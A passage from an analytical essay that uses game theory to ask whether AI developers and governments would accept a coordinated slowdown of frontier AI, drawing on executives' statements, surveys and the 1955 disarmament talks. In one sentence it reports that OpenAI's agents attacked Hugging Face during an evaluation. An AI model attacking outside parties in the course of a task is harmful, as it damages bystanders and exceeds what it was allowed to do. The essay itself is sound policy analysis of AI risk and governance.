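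It is hard to tell which game that last promise fits. A company that would slow down regardless of what its rivals did has S > P for that slowdown, so it is not in a prisoner's dilemma over it. But a company that doesn't wait for Congress might still wait for its rivals, and Altman's hints of a pact suggest that he would like them to join.

Below the chief executives, people with many different rankings signed the petition. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also by thezvi, collects comments from signers. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who writes as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause, for the sake of eliminating death and disease. So viemccoy appears to have deadlock preferences about a permanent ban, though not about a slower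 pace. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

### Those who judge the risk low

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the clearest call for speed. Just after Amodei and Altman called for pacing, he said in an interview that AI should be developed "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. His main reason was that he did not believe in the danger. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. He put the risk that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero, as Dina (2026) noted in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects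 AI Slowdown* reported that he also saw no conflict between speed and safety, since moving fast should not mean releasing unsafe products.

This is an extreme form of premise 2 of the deadlock objection. If the risk is zero, a common halt delays the benefits and makes nobody safer, so Huang should reject it however well governments enforced it. His position is not absolute, though. Zero risk by 2030 need not mean zero risk by 2040, and in August he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. He meant this as advice to a lab in difficulty, so it is compatible with opposing a slowdown for everyone. But it implies that some level of danger would change his mind.

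Nvidia also has a different stake in the race than a developer does. It can sell chips to all the competitors, so it profits whoever wins. Since a shared benefit can put two evenly matched rivals in a deadlock, it is unsurprising that Nvidia, which gets the benefit without the rivalry, prefers the race. But Nvidia's consent matters less than a frontier developer's, because the developers could agree to slow down without Nvidia.

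Huang matters more as an adviser to the US government. He pressed Amodei over his warnings at the White House (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*). PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* reports that he told Donald Trump he agreed the doomsayers were perpetrating a hoax. If Trump does think so, he judges the risk to be close to zero, and the United States would be in a deadlock over any halt that required sacrifices for as long as he decides its policy. Yet Hassabis described the administration's response to his watchdog proposal as "very positive", although his account is second-hand and he is promoting the proposal. Calling the warnings a hoax also does not establish whether Trump would support a halt that China observed too. The administration's preference is therefore unclear, although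 the president's comments about the danger suggest deadlock.

### Zuckerberg's argument from incentives

In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected calls for mutual restraint, saying that it was up to each company to make its own technology safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He argued that companies already have powerful commercial and legal reasons to do so, and pointed to Meta's delay of its own Muse model (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026). He added that a company with safety concerns could pause by itself, and that demand would push companies to be safe (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

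Conitzer's model can make this argument precise. In the version where risks add up, a developer that starts alone gets 1 − r and ignores the equal damage r to its rival. If the law made it pay for that damage in full, it would get 1 − 2r and its rival would get 0. If both started, their payments would cancel out and each would again get 1 − 2r.

| r | Each developer's payoff if both start | With full compensation, a developer | Game without compensation |
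|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | starts | Deadlock |
| 3/4 | −1/2 | holds back, even if its rival starts | Prisoner's dilemma |

With full compensation, no level of risk r creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which developers race and regret it. If r is below 1/2, they race and are glad that both did. If r is above 1/2, each holds back without any agreement. So Zuckerberg can consistently oppose a coordinated slowdown and support pauses by individual companies. His view amounts to a deadlock when the risk is low and harmony when it is high.

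The argument fails if companies don't pay for all the harm they might do. Customers can leave a company whose product fails them, but Hugging Face was a bystander when OpenAI's agents attacked it during an evaluation. Courts can make a company compensate bystanders only up to what it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue. The incentives Zuckerberg describes are therefore weakest for the disasters that worry Amodei most.

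Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, called Zuckerberg an accelerationist and argued that, in game theory, a coordinated effort is doomed if one party doesn't comply. That is too strong as a general rule, since a party that is far behind may not matter, but it applies better to Meta, whose models had just reached the frontier. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the petition, so not everyone at the company shares Zuckerberg's view.

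### Accepting the danger and racing anyway

None of the company heads quoted above has endorsed premise 3 of the objection by saying that speed or victory is worth a serious danger. This is unsurprising, because a chief executive who said so would be telling regulators and the public that the company preferred to risk their lives even when nobody was forcing it to.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. In a post that Conitzer quotes, he wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also race, so even if Coxon is right about what the two companies are doing, we don't know whether they would accept a way out of the race.

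Arguments about China can be objections to holding back alone rather than signs of a preference for racing. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued in 2025 that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". China would not gain that advantage if it stopped too, so someone who cared only about the advantage could be in a prisoner's dilemma. But the delay and bureaucracy would remain, which would give someone who objected mainly to those a reason to refuse a mutual moratorium as well.

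### Musk and the Chinese side

Elon Musk, the head of xAI, has publicly supported mutual restraint at least once. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He announced xAI a few months later. He has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, but xAI was the one leading developer that thezvi found conspicuously missing from the signatures on the 2026 petition. The 2023 letter and his risk estimate are not enough to establish what he would accept now.

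Statements by Chinese leaders are even weaker evidence about this ranking. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute used the announcement as evidence that China would not stop if America did. Even if that is true, it only means that China prefers racing to restraint when its rival is restrained (T > R), which holds in both a prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock. President Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but acknowledging that risk does not amount to agreeing to a halt.

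One Chinese response to Anthropic's proposal suggests another obstacle. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published within two weeks of the June post, pointed out that the post came soon after Anthropic reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. A government that would like the restraint may still reject the offer if it suspects a commercial motive.

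### Why these statements are weak evidence

A developer in a deadlock can safely say "we would stop if they did", so the statement is weak evidence that a developer is in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. Suppose also that 95 per cent of developers in a prisoner's dilemma would make the statement, and that 60 per cent of those in a deadlock would make it to look responsible. Hearing it should then raise the observer's probability of a prisoner's dilemma from 50 per cent to only about 61 per cent. A refusal to make the statement would be stronger evidence, raising the probability of a deadlock from 50 per cent to about 89 per cent.

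These percentages are invented, but the asymmetry is probably real, because refusing to slow down attracts more criticism than promising to do so conditionally. This asymmetry makes Zuckerberg's rejection of a coordinated slowdown better evidence than Altman's support for one. But even a refusal can be misleading, since a speaker who expects rivals to cheat may reject an agreement because they expect to end up with S, although they would gladly have R. Amodei's warning against a unilateral American delay is a refusal of this sort.

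Those who raise alarms and those who offer reassurance all have a commercial reason to say what they say, so pointing to the motive does not help much in deciding whom to believe. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic called for a coordinated pause a week after filing confidentially for its share sale, and within a month of overtaking OpenAI as the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion. Warnings about a product's power may impress investors, and a pause would protect whoever is ahead. Conitzer doubts that any company would base its marketing on how much damage its product can do, and believes that many of the employees who raise concerns are sincere. Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Meta, which had new models to release, had at least as much to gain from offering reassurance.

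Developers' warnings about extinction also don't show how they rank the possible outcomes. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September 2026, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. A person could agree with both statements and still refuse a long halt because it would delay AI's benefits. At Davos, Amodei predicted that AI would help cure cancer and then spoke of "immense and grave risks", according to a World Economic Forum transcript. His two remarks are consistent with any of the games, because they don't show how much of the benefit he would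 give up to avoid the risks.

### Which game the words fit

If the speakers mean what they say, their words fit the games as follows.

| Speaker | Restraint in question | Mutual or unilateral | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Pause on bigger models | Mutual | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt |
| Amodei | Slower pace; temporary halt | Mutual, with verification | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt |
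| Altman | Slower pace | Both | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or harmony |
| Zuckerberg | Industry-wide slowdown | Mutual | Deadlock at the present risk |
| Huang | Any slowdown | Not specified | Deadlock |
| Trump | None specified | Neither | Unclear, leaning to deadlock |
| Musk | Six-month pause, in 2023 | Mutual | Unclear today |
| Wu and Xi | None specified | Neither | Unclear |

The heads of three leading American labs say they want some form of common restraint, and the head of a fourth, Meta, rejects it. If we take Zuckerberg at his word, the usual claim that every developer would prefer mutual restraint to a race is false. Whether his refusal would block an agreement depends on how the other three respond. They could slow down together and let Meta gain ground, but Favaro and Clark have warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets less cautious developers catch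 up. If the three labs see Meta as less cautious, one company with deadlock preferences is enough to keep all four racing.

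## Surveys of decision-makers, researchers and the public

Chief executives and presidents reveal little in their statements about how they rank a race and a halt, partly because they are speaking to an audience. A confidential survey can relieve some of the pressure of speaking publicly. Researchers can also ask each side what it thinks the other wants, then compare the answers with what the other side says it wants. The psychologist Scott Plous used this comparison to study the nuclear arms race.

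### The perceptual dilemma

*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) drew on survey data from the United States Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and on a review of American and Soviet political declarations. Plous concluded that both sides most wanted mutual disarmament, but that each believed the other most wanted to arm alone. He called this a perceptual dilemma, in contrast to the prisoner's dilemma usually used to model the arms race. In a perceptual dilemma, the two sides have different payoff matrices in mind, and neither matrix matches the real value of the outcomes.

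Each side prefers R to T but thinks its rival prefers T to R. If each would also rather arm than be the only one to disarm (P > S), the real game is a stag hunt.

A race driven by mistaken beliefs about a rival can look like a deadlock from outside. Suppose two AI developers both put the risk of losing control at 20 per cent, but each wrongly believes that the other puts it at 1 per cent and will race regardless. In the earlier LessWrong example, a developer who puts the risk at 20 per cent values a mutual halt at 0, a mutual race at −1.60 and holding back alone at −2.20. Both therefore race rather than hold back alone, and neither proposes a halt because each expects the other to refuse. Two deadlocked developers would behave the same way, but these two would both sign an enforced halt.

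The two sides wouldn't need much trust to stop racing, even without enforcement. If t is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth −2.20(1 − t) and racing is worth −1.00t − 1.60(1 − t), so holding back is better once t is above 37.5 per cent. Oye's advice to think of deadlock first would mislead an analyst here unless they also asked each side what it believed about the other.

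Plous's evidence has a weakness that any replication would share. If Americans say the Soviets want to arm alone, while the Soviets say they want mutual disarmament, the Americans may have misread the Soviets, or the Soviets may have described themselves too favorably. Survey answers can't distinguish between these explanations, and stand-ins for a Soviet elite are even further removed from the people who made the decisions. Australian researchers later put the question to federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, and army and peace groups. These outsiders saw a prisoner's dilemma between the superpowers more often than a perceptual dilemma, and many thought both nations were aggressive. Outsiders have less reason to flatter either side, but they know less about what either side wants.

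Both readings rank mutual disarmament above mutual armament, so they differ in how they order R and T. If either is right, Oye's example of two superpowers that prefer arms racing to arms control doesn't fit the 1980s. Plous later compared two strategies for such a dilemma in a laboratory (Plous 1987), and returned to the choice between the two models after the Cold War in *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous 1993).

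The American and Chinese governments may similarly be wrong about each other. Axios quoted a US Treasury official who said that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". China called the American companies' plea for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The Treasury official's reason would no longer apply if China paused, but President Trump has given another that might still apply. He told reporters in September that America was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). A common halt might preserve the American lead, but neither country could win while the halt lasted.

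### What researchers' risk estimates imply

No one seems to have repeated Plous's design for AI. Most surveys of AI researchers have instead asked how risky they think AI is, which is one input to a ranking of outcomes. The usual baseline is AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent.

Other groups give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the same question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, and the mean was 50.5. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of extinction, so it was not a random sample. The adapted question also added the word "unimpeded", which probably made it more about the risk of a race than the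 risk of AI in general.

The most useful estimates for the deadlock objection are conditional on the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the probability of a deadly AI-related global catastrophe in two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

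| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points |

If we treat the slow scenario as restraint and the rapid one as a race, only the difference in catastrophe risk between them counts against racing. Someone who accepts the median forecasts and looks ahead to 2100 should prefer the race if its extra benefits exceed 8 per cent of the harm from the catastrophe. Looking ahead only to 2030, the threshold is 0.92 per cent, though the benefits also have less time to add up. Both optimists and pessimists among the forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because policy and society have less time to adapt.

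However, the scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, not in whether anyone held back. Progress might be rapid because the technology turned out to be easy to develop, in which case not all of the 8 points would be due to racing.

To compare these estimates with the deadlock limit, we can use the limit to calculate how bad doom must be, at a given risk, before a person would prefer a halt. With W = 1 and L = −0.5, P is zero when |D| = 0.25(1 − p)/p. The last column of the next table adds a benefit from the race, such as new medicines, that both sides would share and value as much as victory.

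| Respondents | Median estimate | Halt preferred if doom is worse than victory is good by a factor of | With the shared benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 4.75 | 23.75 |
| Forecasting experts, rapid progress, by 2100 | 10% | 2.25 | 11.25 |
| Harvard audience, before the event | about 50% | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The rows cover different events over different periods, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, a researcher who puts the risk at 5 per cent and cares mainly about who wins would want a halt if they thought extinction at least five times as bad as victory is good. The LessWrong example assumed nine times. A researcher with the same estimate who strongly wants the medicines might well prefer the race. Nobody asked the respondents how bad they thought doom would be, or how much they wanted the benefits, so their answers don't show which game any of them is in.

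### Doubts about the estimates

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey, arguing that its questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven responded. If others declined for Dietterich's reason, the survey missed some of the people most likely to judge the risk low, whose views are the ones that matter for premise 2 of the objection. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replied that people underestimate how robust its methods are because of misunderstandings.

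A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the existential threat did not figure prominently in the answers.

Both results can be right, since a person may put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent when asked and still worry more from day to day about disinformation. But the London result suggests that many researchers don't have extinction in mind when they think about how fast AI should advance. Someone who leaves it out ranks a race against a halt as though p were close to zero, whatever estimate they might give if pressed.

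### The pace researchers want

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Researchers in the 2023 survey had disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. Opinion may have moved towards restraint since then, but the two surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't establish a trend.

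The majority includes both people who want a slower pace and people who want to stop. Some of those who want a slower pace may be in a deadlock over a full stop, like the OpenAI employee who signed the July petition and promised to fight any permanent pause.

Another survey, described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), offered finer choices. Field asked people with different careers in AI when "we" should build AGI: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; or as fast as possible. About a tenth of the 1,090 people he emailed took part. The word "we" makes this a better question than most, because respondents don't have to consider what a rival would do. Someone who picks the last option presumably prefers a race to any common slowdown, whereas someone who picks "eventually" probably doesn't. If the question had been about their own company, their answers would also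 have reflected the fear of falling behind.

That fear may explain another finding. Tech Brew (2025) reported that researchers who believe AGI is inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. Some may favour speed because they like what they expect AGI to bring. Others may favour it because they think a common halt is impossible, so they have compared racing only with holding back alone and have not considered R. This second group would look like deadlock players in a survey, but might accept a halt if somebody showed them a workable one.

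### Staff at the developers

Staff at the leading companies are closer to the decision than most researchers, but no one appears to have published a representative survey of them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition, comes closest, but it records only those who signed. An employee who didn't sign may have preferred the race, distrusted the US government or never seen the petition.

The petition's text does describe one part of the game, the pressure against slowing down alone. The signatories write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Their only statement about a common slowdown is that the world "may need the option to buy time".

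John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Two developers in Plous's perceptual dilemma lack this knowledge, since each wants restraint but doesn't know that the other does. If they were in a deadlock instead, common knowledge of each other's preferences would only show them that there was no deal to make.

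Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His figure is at or above the stag hunt limit in the LessWrong example. But researchers who speak to newspapers about extinction are, like the Harvard audience, unlikely to be typical of their colleagues.

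### The public

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. Slightly under half thought it extremely or very important for the government to promote competition with China, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 per cent said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not to stop it, a distinction that also matters for researchers.

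The public is stricter about superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In it, 64 per cent of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the result.

Roussel and colleagues treat such polls as a sign that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. Their model, though, uses the harm that a state perceives, and the public is not a player. Voters can change what a government wants only if the government expects political consequences for ignoring them. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but his administration has still rejected a slowdown.

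### Questions for the people who decide

No one seems to have published a survey asking the leaders of AI developers to rank the four outcomes. Surveys of people nearer to power have covered other subjects. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035, and more than 80 per cent foresaw fragmented governance of AI, but someone who forecasts fragmentation may want the opposite. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports what national security practitioners believe AI can do. Those beliefs affect how much they think winning the race is worth, but the report does not cover whether they would give it up.

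A better questionnaire would begin with a definite restraint, for example a one-year halt on training models above a stated size, which inspectors verify in every country that has such models. It could then have four parts:

1. Rate four outcomes from 0 to 100: everyone halts, everyone continues, only you continue, only you halt.
2. Give the ratings you would expect from your main rival.
3. For each outcome, estimate the chance of catastrophe. If everyone continues, estimate your chance of finishing first.
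4. State the longest common halt that you would still prefer to the race.

The ratings would show which game the developers are playing, and comparing them with the rival's guesses would reveal a perceptual dilemma. The estimates of risk and victory would help distinguish a developer that thinks the race is safe from one that expects to win it. Interviewers should ask the same questions about common safety tests and about a slower pace.

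Leaders might still give the respectable answer, a problem that a survey method called randomised response can partly solve. Each respondent rolls a die in private before answering whether they would rather everyone continued than everyone halted. Those who roll a one say yes, those who roll a two say no, and the rest tell the truth. A yes therefore doesn't reveal any one person's view, but researchers can still estimate the true share from the total. If 40 per cent say yes, the estimate is (0.40 − 1/6)/(4/6), or 35 per cent. Its standard error is a little over 2 percentage points with a thousand respondents, but about 23 with ten chief executives. The method could therefore measure opinion among a company's staff, but would reveal very little about the views of so small a group of leaders.

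## What developers and governments do when binding restraint is on offer

Like the players who voted on the inspector, a developer in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a rule that binds every rival, and one in a deadlock should resist it. How developers respond to such a rule can therefore settle which game they are in when statements and surveys leave the question open, but binding restraint is rarely offered.

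Refusing a rule is good evidence of deadlock only if the rule would actually restrain the rival. A player that keeps any treaty it signs may face a rival that has a chance c of cheating undetected. With the payoffs of Matrix 1 (R = 3, P = 2, S = 0), signing is then worth 3(1 − c) to the player and a race is worth 2, so the player signs only if c is below one third. With the deadlock payoffs of Matrix 2 (R = 2, P = 3), signing is worth 2(1 − c), which is less than 3 even when c is zero. If c is one half, a player with either set of payoffs refuses, so an observer cannot tell from the refusal which set it has. The same calculation applies to a law that leaves out a foreign rival, with c as the chance that this rival races ahead.

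Accepting a binding rule can also be misleading evidence of a player's preferences. A deadlock player may back a rule because it requires little of that player, because it burdens a competitor more, or because the player expects it never to take effect.

### The disarmament talks of 1955

In June 1954 Britain and France proposed a treaty to cut armies and abolish nuclear weapons in stages. Each stage would begin only after a control body confirmed that it was ready to enforce that stage. The Soviet Union rejected the plan at first, accepted it as a basis for talks in September, seemed to withdraw that acceptance in February 1955 and renewed it in March (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths, *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, 1965). On 10 May it went much further, accepting the Western position on the size of armies, the timing of nuclear disarmament and a single control body.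 It also conceded that a state could hide nuclear weapons from inspectors, and it offered permanent control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields.

The Soviet offer had serious flaws. It called for closing all overseas bases by the end of 1957, which would have hurt the United States far more than the Soviet Union. It also left punishment of violators to the United Nations Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

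Still, the American delegate, James Wadsworth, said on 12 May that he was gratified to see the Soviet Union accept Western concepts "in a large measure". Six days later the Western delegates suspended the talks, despite Soviet opposition, until after a summit in Geneva in July. There the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, presented a revised Soviet plan that dropped the two-year timetable and the closure of bases. The Western leaders replied only that fixed control posts could not guard against a surprise attack and did not mention their own proposals from the spring. President Eisenhower instead proposed "Open Skies", under which the two countries would exchange blueprints of their military establishments and photograph each other's territory from the air. On 6 September his disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on every position the United States had taken before the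 summit.

In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (1990), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used declassified American papers to explain this retreat. He found that the two sides had been close to agreement on the main terms by May, but that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time. The game was therefore deadlock and not a prisoner's dilemma. One of the papers was a memorandum to Eisenhower from the secretary of defense, Charles Wilson. Officials refused to declassify much of it in 1982 and released it in full only in July 1989, 34 years after Wilson wrote it.

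### A government with more than one ranking

In January 1955 the Defense Department judged that continuing the arms race was less of a risk to American security than any disarmament agreement then attainable. In payoff terms, it preferred mutual defection to mutual cooperation (P > R). *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956*, an official history (Condit 1998), reports that the department still wanted to keep negotiating. It expected talks to expose the Soviet position to allies and neutral countries, and to keep the United States in the lead of negotiations that public fear of nuclear war made unavoidable. A deadlock player would also negotiate if it wanted to pass for a prisoner's dilemma player.

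The military had held this view for some time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) called it "most unrealistic" to expect any agreement with Moscow that would not seriously harm American security.

The State Department, by contrast, preferred adequately safeguarded disarmament to a continued arms race, because the Soviet Union would soon be able to damage the United States so badly that no nuclear war could serve a rational purpose. But it admitted that nobody could tell in advance how well inspection would work.

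Officials argued over these positions at a meeting recorded in *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955). One State Department official asked whether the group supported the idea, which he attributed to the Defense paper, that the American plan should be "most unacceptable to the Soviet Union". Wilson rejected that approach and said he wanted a fair plan that both countries could accept. General Herbert Loper, who by this account had proposed the idea, agreed that the effort should be honest. He explained that the military services thought no disarmament plan would serve American interests unless Soviet intentions fundamentally changed.

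Eisenhower's own ranking depended on inspection. In February he told the National Security Council (1955) that he would accept the abolition of nuclear weapons "right this minute" under a foolproof system, even without cuts in conventional forces. But he had become convinced that nobody could devise such a system. Talk of disarmament reminded him of Carthage, which the Romans attacked after its citizens relied on Roman promises and gave up their arms.

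Stassen tried to find a restraint that everyone in Washington could accept. In May he advised the National Security Council (1955) to stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons and to seek a levelling-off of armaments under inspection. His plan would in effect have frozen America's nuclear superiority, yet the Joint Chiefs opposed it too. At a meeting on 30 June, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, disagreed with Wilson and the Chiefs. Eisenhower then put off a decision and ordered another study of inspection.

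| | Disarmament with inspection they could trust | Disarmament they expected to get |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department and Joint Chiefs | Acceptable in principle, alongside or after a political settlement | Worse than the arms race |
| State Department | Better than the arms race | Uncertain, but worth trying in steps |
| Eisenhower | Better than the arms race | Doubtful, with no decision in June 1955 |

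The government that drew back in September therefore had no single ranking of R and P. Evangelista similarly argues that advocates of tit-for-tat, the strategy of answering each move in kind, treat a state as one actor and overlook the domestic pressures to arm. If a Soviet concession mainly set American departments against each other, it could not bring a matching American concession.

### Deadlock, distrust or a fear of losing the lead?

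Distrust could explain the whole dispute without any deadlock. Suppose both departments had the payoffs of Matrix 1, but State put the chance of undetected Soviet cheating at 20 per cent and Defense put it at 50 per cent. The arms race would be worth 2 to each department, while a treaty would be worth 2.4 to State and 1.5 to Defense, so State would sign and Defense would refuse. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Anderson gave this kind of reason when he worried that the United States would keep an agreement more conscientiously than the Soviet Union. If distrust was the reason, better inspection would have persuaded Defense to sign.

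However, some of the Defense Department's objections would have remained even with perfect inspection. It feared that disclosing American forces would help an aggressor by revealing hidden assets. The Joint Chiefs wanted other major disputes settled before or together with disarmament. Their chairman, Admiral Arthur Radford, complained that effective inspection would mean vast policing and spying systems on both sides. An official who rejected strong inspection for that reason and also considered weak inspection unsafe could not accept any treaty.

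The Chiefs did design an inspection system that autumn. They estimated that its main phase would need 35,738 people on the ground, then sent the plan back within weeks because the number might look excessive. By then Stassen had already placed the reservation on the disarmament that the inspectors were supposed to verify.

McDonnell (*Working with the Adversary*, 2023) puts more weight on relative advantage. Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons as a cheaper defence than a huge army, and he worried that calls for disarmament would reduce the American lead in them. A halt that removes one side's lead can leave that side worse off than a race would, as in the earlier examples of unequal gains.

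McDonnell's account of Open Skies also shows how easily the test can go wrong. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected the proposal within hours, even though cheating would have been easy to detect, because a country can't easily conceal that it has refused to let a plane fly over. Although the refusal looks like deadlock, it is hardly any evidence about disarmament, because the offer was lopsided. The Soviet Union already knew where American bases were, while the United States knew much less about Soviet ones, so Moscow would have given up more useful information than it gained. Eisenhower had remarked the day before his speech that the United States would lose nothing by such flights.

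We also don't know whether Soviet leaders meant their offer of 10 May. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest it may have been a tactic to relax tensions and discourage the rearming of West Germany, but they add that the West never explored its possibilities or ambiguities. If Soviet leaders were bluffing, American acceptance would have exposed them, but the United States refused.

Evangelista's label fits the Defense Department well. It fits the government as a whole only for the treaties then under discussion, because Eisenhower and Dulles wanted some kind of restraint but could not agree with the military on one. Soon afterwards, in 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union adopted a narrower restraint when both stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

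### The laws that AI developers have faced

Nobody has yet made AI developers an offer as far-reaching as the one of May 1955. The laws they have fought over since 2025 mostly require them to publish safety plans, report incidents or admit auditors, and do not order anyone to slow down. Support for such a law is therefore evidence only of a developer's willingness to accept light common rules. A company that opposes one on principle would probably oppose a halt too, since a halt would be a heavier burden, unless its objection is that light rules burden companies without making anyone safer.

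California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks earlier, arguing that without such a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This is a prisoner's dilemma argument, and a company acted on it. But Anthropic already published a safety policy, so complying required less change from it than from a company that had none, and its support would also make sense if it only wanted to raise its rivals' costs.

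OpenAI took a middle course. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. Such a request could weaken a law by letting companies choose the most lenient regulator, but it could equally come from a company that accepts common rules and wants to avoid proving the same thing to several authorities.

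The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act.

Meta's reason may be sincere, since the code is voluntary and refusing to sign it did not free Meta from the Act. But xAI accepted the safety chapter while rejecting the rules on copyright and transparency, so objections to those rules cannot explain why Meta turned down the safety chapter too. Of the five companies' choices about the code, Meta's is the closest to what we would expect from a deadlock player, and it is consistent with Mark Zuckerberg's later rejection of a coordinated slowdown.

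### Money and pre-emption

Companies that dislike a state law can ask Congress to override it, which lawyers call pre-emption. A prisoner's dilemma player has good reason to want this, because a national rule applies to every American rival on the same terms, while fifty state laws may conflict. A deadlock player wants pre-emption because it removes existing rules. The two disagree about what should replace the state laws.

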